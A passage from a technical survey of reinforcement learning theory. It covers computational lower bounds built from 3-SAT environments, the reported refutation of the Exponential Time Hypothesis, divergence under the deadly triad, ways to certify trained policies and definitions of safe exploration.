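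Weisz and colleagues' environments require exponentially many queries, but they have very many actions. Polynomially many samples are enough when the number of actions is small and fixed, or when both $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are linear in known features. For years nobody found a fast algorithm for these cases.

### A logic puzzle as an environment

*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) shows why by turning 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into an MDP with linear optimal values. A 3-SAT formula has $v$ variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". The task is to find an assignment that makes every clause true. Checking an assignment is easy, but 100 variables allow about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ of them. Suppose that exactly one assignment, $w^*$, satisfies the formula. The environment works as follows.

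1. A state consists of an assignment $w$ and the number of steps taken so far, $t$.
2. The environment picks a clause that $w$ violates. The three actions each flip one of the variables in that clause.
3. The episode ends with a large reward when the learner reaches $w^*$. If it hasn't done so by step $H$, the episode ends with a reward that is almost always zero.

If $w$ violates "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", then $a$ and $b$ are false and $c$ is true in $w$. The solution $w^*$ satisfies the clause, so it differs from $w$ in at least one of the three variables. Some action therefore always brings the learner one flip closer to $w^*$, and a learner that knew $w^*$ would reach it in at most $v$ steps.

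The rewards also have to make the optimal values linear. Let $\text{dist}(w,w^*)$ be the number of variables on which the two assignments differ. One choice that works is to make the expected reward at the end of an episode

$$\left(1 - \frac{t + \text{dist}(w,w^*)}{H+v}\right)^{r}.$$

A flip towards $w^*$ adds 1 to $t$ and subtracts 1 from the distance, so it leaves this expression unchanged, and a flip away from $w^*$ lowers it. The expression is therefore also the optimal value of every state along the way. If we write true as $1$ and false as $-1$, the distance is $(v - \sum_i w_i w_i^*)/2$, a weighted sum of the variables. Its $r$-th power is a weighted sum of products of at most $r$ variables. The features are these products, scaled by known factors that depend on $t$, and the unknown weights encode $w^*$.

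With $v = 100$, $H = 9{,}900$ and $r = 3$, there are 166,751 features. The best policy has an expected reward of at least $0.99^3 \approx 0.970$, while an episode that runs out of time receives a reward of 1 with probability below $10^{-6}$ and otherwise receives nothing. A learner that runs 10,000 episodes without solving the puzzle therefore has less than a 1% chance of seeing any reward. With $r = 1$ there would be only 101 features, but an episode that runs out of time would have an expected reward of up to 0.01, so the learner could estimate from repeated episodes which flips bring it closer to a solution.

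### From a fast learner to a fast puzzle solver

A program could solve 3-SAT given a polynomial-time learner for all environments with linear optimal values. It would run the learner and simulate the environment for it. The program can compute the states, actions and features from the formula. It can't compute the probability of a reward at step $H$, which depends on the unknown solution, so it always returns a reward of zero at that step.

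The argument requires the true reward to be so rare that the learner is unlikely to encounter it. If the learner's running time is $d^q$, let $H = v^{q+2}$ and $r = q+2$. There are then at most about $v^{q+2}$ features, so the learner has time for at most about $v^{q(q+2)}$ episodes. The chance of a reward at step $H$ is below $v^{-(q+1)(q+2)}$ per episode, so the learner almost certainly never receives one. It must still output a good policy with high probability, and following that policy leads to $w^*$.

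This program handles only formulas with at most one solution, but in 1985 Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that a fast randomized algorithm for such formulas would give one for all of 3-SAT. So no polynomial-time learner exists unless NP = RP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. RP is the class where a randomized algorithm can find the answer in polynomial time, with a limited chance of missing a "yes". Hardly any complexity theorist believes the two are equal. Kane and colleagues also replaced each three-way choice with two successive two-way choices, so the result holds even with two actions.

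The same environment is easy for a learner with a simulator and unlimited computing time. The learner queries any assignment and finds out from the available flips which clause it violates. It then searches by brute force for an assignment that satisfies every clause seen so far, and queries that. Each new assignment either solves the formula or violates a clause the learner hasn't seen before. A formula with 400 clauses therefore takes at most 401 assignments, and the computing time is spent on the searches between queries.

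The construction depends on random rewards. If the environment gave the exact expected reward at step $H$, then after one episode the learner could calculate its distance from the solution. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, note that an older algorithm solves the problem in time of order $dH$ when both transitions and rewards are deterministic.

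These are worst-case results. The 2022 paper opens with the question of whether famous systems need as much computation as they use, such as the 5,000 specialized processors that ran for 13 days to train the board-game program AlphaZero. The theorem rules out a fast learner that works in every environment with linear optimal values, but it doesn't settle how much computation any particular game requires.

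### An exponential bound and the hypothesis behind it

Assuming NP ≠ RP rules out polynomial-time algorithms but not slightly slower ones. Ruling those out takes a stronger assumption. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that for some constant $c > 0$ no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with $v$ variables in time $2^{cv}$. The randomized version extends this to algorithms that use randomness.

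The first construction can't make full use of such an assumption, because a larger $r$ hides the reward better but also adds features. The learner may start to see rewards at step $H$ after a quasi-polynomial number of episodes (more than any polynomial, but far fewer than exponentially many). In 2023 Kane and colleagues therefore divided the episode into rounds. In each round the learner goes through the variables and chooses which to flip. The final reward is a product with one factor per round, and each factor shrinks as the number of flips in its round grows. A learner that knew the solution would make all its corrections in the first round.

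A learner that doesn't know a satisfying assignment could try to keep the reward high by flipping nothing, so the environment keeps presenting violated clauses and forces the learner to flip a variable in each. To ensure that there are always enough violated clauses, the proof starts from a version of 3-SAT where either some assignment satisfies the formula or every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. If an assignment violates fewer, the formula must be satisfiable. Until the learner finds such an assignment, the forced flips make the reward exponentially small.

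Under the randomized ETH, this rules out any learner with a running time of

$$\exp\left(\min\{d^{1/4}, H^{1/4}\}\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The best known algorithms take about $\exp(\min\{d, \sqrt{H}\})$. With $d = H = 10{,}000$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the lower bound is $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ and the upper bound is $e^{100} \approx 3 \times 10^{43}$. For environments with many more features, at least $H^{\log H}$, the 2023 paper raises the lower bound to nearly $\exp(\sqrt{H})$, which almost matches the upper bound.

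### October 2026: ETH is false

AI models have since refuted the hypothesis. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) gives 16 October as the date when an unreleased OpenAI model found its refutation, with a version for the proof checker Lean a day later. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October. Their algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables in time

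$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, so for any $c > 0$ the running time is below $2^{cn}$ for all large enough $n$. A deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomized one, so the randomized ETH is false as well.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains where the square root in Anthropic's bound comes from. The algorithm turns the formula into a network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits and every node has a table indexed by its strings. The number of satisfying assignments is the sum, over all possible strings, of the product of the table entries. To compute this sum, the algorithm rewrites the condition that neighbouring nodes agree on their shared strings as a signed sum of terms that take less computation, merges groups of nodes, and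 repeats. Each level of this recursion squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by about $1/\sqrt{2}$. After $j$ levels there are about $2^{2^j}$ nodes, and the exponent is smaller by a factor of $2^{j/2}$, which is the square root of the logarithm of the number of nodes.

An improvement this slow has no practical use. Majdoddin estimates that, even with his refinements, Anthropic's bound beats the best earlier algorithms for general 3-SAT only for formulas with at least about $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables, far more than the about $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

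The 2022 result still holds because it doesn't depend on ETH, and a slightly subexponential algorithm is still far from polynomial time. The 2023 exponential bound and a quasi-polynomial bound in the 2022 paper rest on a premise that no longer holds. These two bounds no longer rule anything out, though they are still correct as conditional statements.

Much of theoretical computer science was in the same position. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Paturi was calmer and told The Standard that research built around ETH "would not simply disappear".

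### A weaker premise

For reinforcement learning, Paturi is probably right. The reductions still work and need only a new starting assumption about 3-SAT. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes one from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which holds that for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually exceeds $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for every fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

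Their main theorem converts old bounds. Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size $s$ (variables plus clauses) into an instance of another problem with size parameter $N$ of at most about $s^b$. Then, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm solves the other problem in time

$$2^{O\left(N^{1/b-\varepsilon}\right)}$$

for any $\varepsilon > 0$. They prove the same for randomized algorithms under a randomized version of the hypothesis, and also recover the hardness of 3-SAT with a guaranteed fraction of violated clauses.

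Brunner and colleagues don't discuss reinforcement learning, so applying their theorem to it is an inference. In the 2023 construction, $N = \min\{d,H\}$ is at most about $v^4$, so $b = 4$. A learner with running time $2^{N^{1/4-\varepsilon}}$ would solve the puzzle in time about $2^{v^{1-4\varepsilon}}$, contradicting the randomized Satisfiability Hypothesis. The learning bound would therefore hold for every exponent below $1/4$ instead of $1/4$ itself. By the same reasoning, the bound of nearly $\exp(\sqrt{H})$ would become $\exp(H^{1/2-\varepsilon})$.

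The conversion theorem assumes that the reduction writes out a complete instance, whereas the learning reduction answers the learner's queries as they come and fakes the rare rewards. The calculation should still hold because each answer takes little time and the faked rewards almost never matter, but a full proof would have to check this.

### Between hard and easy

The 3-SAT environments show that assuming linear optimal values is not enough for fast learning. But if the values of every policy are linear, a learner with a simulator can find a good policy in polynomial time. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) studies an intermediate case, in which only the policies in a given class are assumed to have linear values and the learner must find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in that class.

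Their first class contains the greedy policies for a second list of features. Each policy scores the actions by a weighted sum of those features and takes the highest-scoring one. This class is infinite, and finding a policy within 0.05 of its best member is NP-hard, even with a simulator that can be queried at any state. That result assumes only P ≠ NP, so the refutation of ETH doesn't affect it. For softmax policies, which choose actions at random with higher probabilities for higher scores, Karimi and Tan ruled out running times that are exponential in slightly less than $d^{1/3}$. This bound assumed the randomized ETH and needs the same repair as the 2023 bound.

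Bellman completeness, the requirement that every one-step update of a representable function is also representable, is more promising. Linear classes with this property need few samples, but neither of the two usual ways of exploring is computationally efficient for them. Adding a bonus for uncertainty, as UCBVI does, works in linear MDPs. It can fail under Bellman completeness alone, because the standard bonuses are not linear in the features and the update of a linear function plus such a bonus may not be linear. A search like GOLF's avoids this problem but requires solving an optimization problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

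*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where starting states and rewards are random but transitions are not. The algorithm works through the episode step by step and builds a set of policies for each step. Every other policy's average feature vector is close to a linear combination of the average feature vectors of the policies in the set, with bounded coefficients. About $d$ policies per step are enough, however many states there are.

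The learner estimates the reward weights from data collected with these policies, then plans as if the estimated rewards were exact. This order avoids an assumption in earlier work that the weights of the value functions stay small. The learner has to find the best action in a given state for given weights, which is simple when there are few actions. An earlier method for the same setting had to search over all states and actions at once.

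The 3-SAT environments also have deterministic transitions and random rewards, so this algorithm would solve them if they were Bellman complete. They can't be unless NP = RP. Their optimal values are weighted sums of products of variables. But the Bellman update of some other weighted sum of these products involves a maximum over three flips, and the result is not, in general, a weighted sum of the same products. In this setting, a fast algorithm therefore exists when the problem is Bellman complete, but almost certainly not without that condition.

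| What is linear in the features | Setting | Polynomial-time learner? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Live interaction | Yes |
| Values of every policy | Simulator | Yes |
| Every one-step update of a linear function | Deterministic transitions, random rewards | Yes |
| Every one-step update of a linear function | Random transitions, many actions | Open |
| Values of every greedy policy in a given class | Simulator | No, unless P = NP |
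| Optimal values | Deterministic transitions and rewards | Yes |
| Optimal values | Deterministic transitions, random rewards | No, unless NP = RP |

For the open case, a 2024 algorithm by Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra is efficient when there are few actions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of actions, and it needs the assumption about small weights. To build a spanning set of policies, the learner must be able to find, for any given direction in feature space, a policy that goes as far as possible in that direction. Mhammedi and colleagues can do this efficiently when transitions are deterministic. Nobody has shown how to do it in general for random transitions, or proved that it can't be done.

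## What can be proved about policies built from neural networks

The fast learners in the last section work with a fixed list of features and adjust one weight per feature. In a neural network, the features change during training, so the proofs don't carry over. One could still hope to prove that training will find a good policy, or to get a certificate for one particular policy after training. Certificates are much easier to get because the policy's weights no longer change, and one can measure how it behaves without knowing why training produced it.

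### How training can diverge

The deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DQN combines function approximation, bootstrapping (learning from its own estimates) and off-policy data (data from a policy other than the one it is evaluating). DQN's data are off-policy because it replays stored transitions from earlier versions of its policy. Sutton and Barto call these three elements the deadly triad because combining them can make the weights grow without limit.

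Two states are enough to show this. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, uses the formula from the earlier A and B example, which predicts a value of $w$ in A and $2w$ in B. This time one weight serves for all time steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. A leads to B, B leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero, so $w = 0$ is exactly right. The learner uses temporal-difference (TD) learning, which evaluates a fixed policy by moving each prediction towards the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state:

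$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma V_w(s') - V_w(s)\right]\varphi(s), \qquad \varphi(A) = 1,\; \varphi(B) = 2.$$

In a lecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Hanna starts with $w = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. In A the prediction is 10 and the target is $0.99 \times 20 = 19.8$, so $w$ rises to 10.98. This also raises the target to 21.74, so the next update from A raises $w$ again. Each update from A increases $w$ by 9.8%, while each update from B reduces it by only 0.4%. If 99% of the data come from A, as in Kang's example, $w$ passes 100,000 after about a hundred updates.

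Removing any one of the three ingredients solves the problem in this example. A table has separate entries for A and B, so raising one doesn't raise the other. A Monte Carlo learner uses the actual return, which is zero, as its target. With on-policy data, almost all the data come from B, because the policy stays there for most of a long run. The weight shrinks to zero on average as long as A supplies less than about 4% of the data.

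### Learning from the policy's own data

The on-policy case has a general guarantee when the values are linear in fixed features. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning then converges with probability 1 along a single endless run of the policy, and bounded the error of the limit. In its usual form, the bound for the limit $\hat V$ is

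$$\|\hat V - V^{\pi}\| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\, \min_w \|V_w - V^{\pi}\|.$$

The norm is the root-mean-square error, weighted by how often the policy visits each state. The factor is 2.3 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 7.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 22.4 at $\gamma = 0.999$. If the best possible weights give an error of 1, TD learning at $\gamma = 0.99$ has an error of at most about 7.

To prove the bound, Kang first shows that with on-policy data, a Bellman update followed by a projection onto the linear functions shrinks the distance between any two value functions to at most $\gamma$ times its original size. This operation leaves $\hat V$ unchanged and maps $V^\pi$ to its best linear fit, so the distance between $\hat V$ and the best fit is at most $\gamma$ times the total error $e$. The best fit's own error, of size $b$, is orthogonal to the difference between $\hat V$ and the best fit, so by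 Pythagoras $e^2 \le b^2 + \gamma^2 e^2$, which rearranges to the bound.

*A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2018) proves that if the learner uses suitable step sizes and draws transitions independently from the policy's long-run distribution, the expected squared distance of the weights from their limit shrinks like $1/t$ after $t$ updates.

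These results are about evaluating one fixed policy, but a learner that keeps improving its policy changes the problem with each update. The error is also an average over the states the policy visits, so it can be small even when the estimates are far off in rare states, and states close to a danger are often rare. If the policy visits a state once in 10,000 steps, that state's estimated value can be wrong by 100 and add at most 1 to the root-mean-square error.

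### Target networks, penalties and width

DQN's main protection against divergence is a target network, a copy of the weights that supplies the targets and is refreshed only occasionally. Suppose the copy in the A and B example has weight $w'$. The learner then fits fixed targets of $1.98w'$ in both states, and with 99% of the data from A, the best fit is $w = 1.94w'$. If the learner completes the fit before each refresh, the weight almost doubles each time. Refreshing earlier gives a smaller factor, but the factor is above 1 for every refresh period.

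Kang proves the general version. If the estimate is fitted completely between refreshes, a target network turns TD learning into a series of regressions, each using targets computed from the previous estimate. The targets stay fixed during each regression, but the series isn't guaranteed to converge.

Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, gives a condition under which target updates make linear Q-learning converge. When the greedy policy changes, Q-learning switches between different linear maps of the error, and the joint spectral radius is the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of these maps can produce. If this rate is below 1 for the complete regressions and the step size is small enough, Q-learning converges to the exact solution of the projected Bellman equation for every sufficiently long refresh period. The same holds for copies that follow the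 learner's weights slowly enough. Lee derives these results for updates without sampling noise and describes how to add the noise. In the A and B example the rate is 1.94, so the theorem doesn't apply. *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (2026) studies a related scheme, also only for linear values. For Q-learning with a table, *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) proves that a fixed refresh schedule is suboptimal.

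Other algorithms guarantee convergence by adding a penalty on large weights, but as Lee notes, they converge to the solution of the penalised problem. That can be far from the right one. Give the A and B example a reward of $-0.98$ in A and $0.02$ in B, which makes the true weight 1, and add $\eta w^2$ to the squared error of each regression. The regressions converge only if $\eta$ is above 0.97, and the limit is then

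$$w = \frac{-0.97}{\eta - 0.97},$$

which is negative. Any penalty strong enough to stop the divergence gets the sign of every value wrong.

Greater width helps in a different way, by giving a model enough weights to fit every target in the data, which makes it behave more like a table. Lee cites a proof that combining target networks with such over-parameterised models can stabilise off-policy learning, but the proof covers linear models and mainly concerns policy evaluation. Another result allows nonlinear models under assumptions about their smoothness and conditioning. Kang notes that with ordinary neural networks, the regression may have several local minima and convergence requires assumptions far beyond what anyone can verify in practice.

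Longer returns make TD learning depend less on bootstrapping. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that under the deadly triad, TD learning converges if it uses actual rewards from enough steps before estimating the rest. In the A and B example, 68 steps are enough.

### Does it matter, if deep reinforcement learning works?

Many engineers would call worst-case theory irrelevant, and they have a point, because a lower bound shows only that the learner fails in some environment, which may not be theirs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and Strub, 2018) makes the related observation that several algorithms successfully combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, so there is at least a partial gap in our understanding.

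Theory explains part of the success of policies built from neural networks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) discusses TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that learned from its own games and so avoided off-policy data. The results on target networks and longer returns explain why these two common engineering choices can help. But they don't explain why a nonlinear network trained on replayed data so often ends up with a good policy, and we can't use them to predict whether it will do so on a new task or how much data it will need.

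Success elsewhere is weak evidence for that prediction, because failures also occur. Kang cites work from 2021 that found the same divergence with neural networks, even when starting from mildly pre-trained features. Rawat warns that small implementation choices can decide whether an algorithm converges, and that it can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic showing a problem. The obvious check, how closely the values satisfy the Bellman equation, is easy to misread. At $\gamma = 0.99$, values that are 100 too high in every state violate the equation by only 1.

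Steier warns that applying linear-MDP bounds to arbitrary deep features violates the bounds' assumptions and creates misleading confidence. He suggests fitting linear values to data from a random policy and checking whether the Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. If they do, the features are inadequate, but passing this check does not prove that they are adequate.

### Testing the finished policy

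A developer can still test the trained policy. Suppose a frozen policy completes 3,000 independent episodes without a failure. If its failure rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is below 5% for every $p$ above 0.0998%. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or the training method. Hoeffding's inequality would give a looser bound of 2.2% from the same data, because it doesn't use the small variance of rare events.

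The number of test episodes needed to rule out a given failure rate is inversely proportional to that rate. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million episodes without a failure, and a single failure weakens the result. If the policy is dangerous, running the tests causes harm.

The policy also has to be chosen before the test. A developer who tests twenty policies and keeps any that never failed needs about 6,000 episodes for each to have the same overall confidence, because each policy tested is another chance for an unsafe one to pass by luck. Further training after the test produces a different policy, which needs a new test.

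Most importantly, the conditions in deployment have to match those in testing. If 2% of real crossings take place in rain and all the tests were done in dry weather, the robot might fall on every rainy crossing. Its failure rate could then be 2.1%, twenty times the certified limit.

### Estimating a policy's value from logs

When testing is too risky, a developer may have a log from another policy $\mu$, such as a human operator or an older controller. Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate the value of a new policy $\pi$. The basic method, importance weighting, multiplies each episode's return $G_i$ by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, as McGill University's *Lecture 20* explains:

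$$\hat V^{\pi} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The unknown transition probabilities appear in both and cancel. If $\mu$ has some chance of taking every action that $\pi$ might take, the estimate is right on average, without assuming that a network can represent the values.

The variance of the importance-sampling estimate can grow exponentially with the horizon, as Kang points out. Suppose there are two actions and 20 steps, the logged actions were chosen uniformly at random, and the new policy is a fixed plan. On average, only one episode in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, follows the plan. That episode gets a weight of 1,048,576, and all others get zero. If the plan always earns a reward of 1, estimating that reward with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 420 million logged episodes, whereas running the plan once would reveal it.

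Limiting the weights makes the estimate vary less but biases it. If returns can't be negative, the bias is always downward, so a lower bound on the value stays valid. In the example, however, a maximum weight of 100 reduces the expected estimate from 1 to about 0.0001.

The method works much better when the policies are similar. If the operator takes the plan's action 90% of the time, about one episode in eight matches the whole plan, and the largest weight is 8.2. With returns between 0 and 1 and about 40,000 episodes, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound within 0.05 of the estimate.

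### Changing a policy only where the log supports it

In 2015 Philip Thomas and colleagues used such lower bounds in an algorithm for high-confidence policy improvement. The algorithm uses one part of the log to search for a promising policy and the other to compute a lower bound on that policy's value. If the bound exceeds the performance of the current policy, the algorithm returns the new one. Otherwise it returns no solution, and the current policy stays in place. With a valid bound, the probability of returning a worse policy is at most $\delta$. The bound must be computed on separate data because the search tends to select policies whose value the first part happens to overestimate.

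The guarantee covers only the average return from a single use of the rule. A company that releases fifty successive updates at $\delta = 0.05$ should expect up to two or three of them to reduce average return. With a long horizon, the rule usually finds no solution.

Baseline bootstrapping, which Romain Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates a model from the log instead of weighting whole episodes. It counts how often each action appears in each state. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy must choose that action with the same probability as the old policy. It is free to optimise its other choices. Suppose the old robot runs from cell 1 in 1% of crossings, and the threshold is 738. A log of 10,000 crossings contains about 100 such runs, so the new robot must also run from cell 1 with probability 1%. A log of 100,000 crossings contains about 1,000, so the new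 policy can change that probability.

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the new policy performs at worst slightly below the old one, by a margin that shrinks as the visit-count threshold rises. Because the new policy copies the old one in rarely visited states, a robot that occasionally fell in those states under the old policy will still do so under the new one. The proof relies on counting visits in a finite problem, so it doesn't extend to their neural-network version, which instead estimates how familiar a state is.

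### PAC-Bayes bounds

Data used to select a policy can't also serve as fresh episodes for testing it. A guarantee based on that data can cover every network that training might have selected, by counting them as for the finite classes earlier. With 100,000 weights of 32 bits each, there are $2^{3{,}200{,}000}$ possible networks, so an accuracy of 0.05 would require about 440 million samples.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace this count with a measure of how far training moved the weights. The developer fixes a probability distribution over weights, the prior $\mu$, before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, the posterior $\rho$. For $n$ independent samples and a loss $L$ between 0 and 1, a common version states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\rho$ at once,

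$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[L] \le \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\hat L] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \mu) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If it is 100, about 22,000 samples are enough for a margin of 0.05. Developers often keep the divergence small by using part of the data to choose the prior and the rest to compute the bound. The guarantee applies to the average over networks drawn from $\rho$, not to any single network.

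In reinforcement learning, successive steps of an episode are not independent. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, account for this with the mixing time $\tau$, roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer matters. From $T$ trajectories of $H$ steps with rewards up to $R$, they get a lower bound on the expected return by subtracting

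$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2(1-\gamma^{2H})}{T(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau\left(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu) + \ln\frac{\sqrt 2}{\delta}\right)}$$

from the observed average. The number of trajectories needed grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$, compared with $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ in earlier bounds. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that is a factor of 100 instead of $10^8$.

They computed the bound repeatedly while training simulated robots with soft actor-critic, a standard deep algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate their values. Their curves for the two-legged HalfCheetah show the bound becoming informative within 100,000 steps. But they had to estimate the mixing time from the data, and an estimate that is too low makes the bound tighter than is justified.

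Their PAC-Bayes bound depends heavily on the mixing-time estimate. With 100 trajectories of 500 steps, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.1$ and rewards from 0 to 1, returns lie between 0 and about 99. Even with zero divergence, the subtracted term is 1.2 for a mixing time of 1 and 36.5 for a mixing time of 1,000, the two ends of the range they tried. For a single frozen policy, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the 100 independent returns gives a subtracted term of 10.7 and requires no mixing time. The added complexity of the PAC-Bayes bound is justified mainly when the same data must be used to select the policy and certify it.

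Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) published numerical error bounds in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*. They trained simulated robots, froze each policy and ran it for 100 episodes. Using these data, they trained a second network to predict the discounted return and computed a PAC-Bayes bound on its squared prediction error. They ran another 100 episodes as a check. Their preferred method splits the data into six parts and uses each part to improve the prior for the next, while a simpler one splits the data in half. The table gives the values for the first of five trained policies in each of four fully trained cases, and for one policy early in training. All errors are relative to the highest observed return.

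| Policy | Test error, six parts | Bound, six parts | Test error, two halves | Bound, two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, fully trained | 0.040 | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| Half-Cheetah, fully trained | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.033 | 0.046 |
| Hopper, fully trained | 0.056 | 0.129 | 0.057 | 0.089 |
| Humanoid, fully trained | 0.107 | 0.269 | 0.107 | 0.229 |
| Hopper, early in training (fourth policy) | 0.155 | 2.850 | 0.186 | 1.324 |

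For fully trained policies, the bounds are usually between one and three times the measured error, which is tight for neural networks. Tasdighi and colleagues credit the repeated splitting for this, but in their results the simpler method gives the smaller bound for 20 of the 25 fully trained policies. Early in training, a bound can be many times the measured error, as in the last row.

These values certify the accuracy of a return predictor. They don't limit how often the robot falls, because a predictor can be accurate about a policy that falls constantly. The bound also assumes independent samples, but Tasdighi and colleagues only kept every third or fifth sample, which doesn't make those samples independent. For Half-Cheetah, keeping every fifth step from 100 episodes of 1,000 steps leaves 20,000 samples from only 100 independent runs.

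Treating a whole environment as one sample avoids this problem. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) lists work since 2021 that uses PAC-Bayes bounds in robotics to train policies with guarantees for unseen environments. If a developer draws 1,000 simulated warehouses independently from a generator, the guarantee holds however the steps within each warehouse depend on each other. It covers the next warehouse from the same generator, but not a real warehouse that the generator would never produce.

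## What it means to explore safely

Certifying a finished policy doesn't prevent damage during learning. Roboticists met this problem early because their learners can break real equipment. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel, began as a workshop paper on exploring safely when the learner knows only roughly how its environment works. One of its examples is a robot helicopter that has a few expert demonstrations of a manoeuvre and has to try variations to improve. The owner can't rule out every crash, but repairs are expensive, so only a low probability of crashing is acceptable. The later version describes how a human novice limits the risk by barely lifting off, landing again, and staying low enough to survive a shutdown.

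Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) included safe exploration among the five research problems about accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In their example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They pointed out that neither the ε-greedy rule nor optimistic exploration tries to avoid danger. Methods that follow one exploratory plan for a long time could do even more harm, because a consistently bad plan can be worse than random mistakes.

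Researchers have since used "safe exploration" for several different requirements. They differ in what they limit and in which policies have to comply.

### Being able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel require that the robot can probably get home whenever someone ends the experiment. Let $\pi_o$ be the exploration policy, $T$ the time of the recall and $s_0$ the home state. With $\delta$ as the permitted failure probability, $\pi_o$ is safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

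$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\Pr\left(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ by following } \pi_o \text{ until } T \text{ and then } \pi_r\right)\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the robot's belief, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in.

Suppose again that reaching the charger on the ledge sends the robot back to cell 1. The robot can then get home from every cell but not from the pit. Suppose also that the slip rate is 0.05 and the recall comes with probability 10% before each step. A robot that runs once and walks from then on gets home with probability 95.5%, which meets a 95% requirement. If it runs once in every crossing, the probability drops to 85%.

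Running from cell 1 is therefore acceptable once but not in every crossing. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar example to show that this requirement applies to the policy as a whole and can't be expressed as a list of safe states and actions. If the robot makes a new plan after every step and allows itself the full 5% risk each time, it can end up running at every step, which violates the requirement.

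The order of $\beta$ and $\pi_r$ in the definition also matters. Suppose the pit has two doors, one leading home and the other to a shaft with no exit, and the robot doesn't know which is which. Some policy would get it out in either case, but the robot can't tell which policy to use, so its chance of returning is only one half.

Replacing the belief with an average environment is also wrong. Suppose a ladder out of the pit is equally likely to be sound or broken. In the average environment, each climb succeeds half the time, so at least one of ten attempts almost always succeeds. In reality, a broken ladder fails every time, so ten attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

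### Limits on harm

A constrained MDP adds a cost $c(s,a)$ to the reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare the main ways of limiting it. One of the most popular is a limit $\ell$ on the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h} c(s_h,a_h)\right] \le \ell.$$

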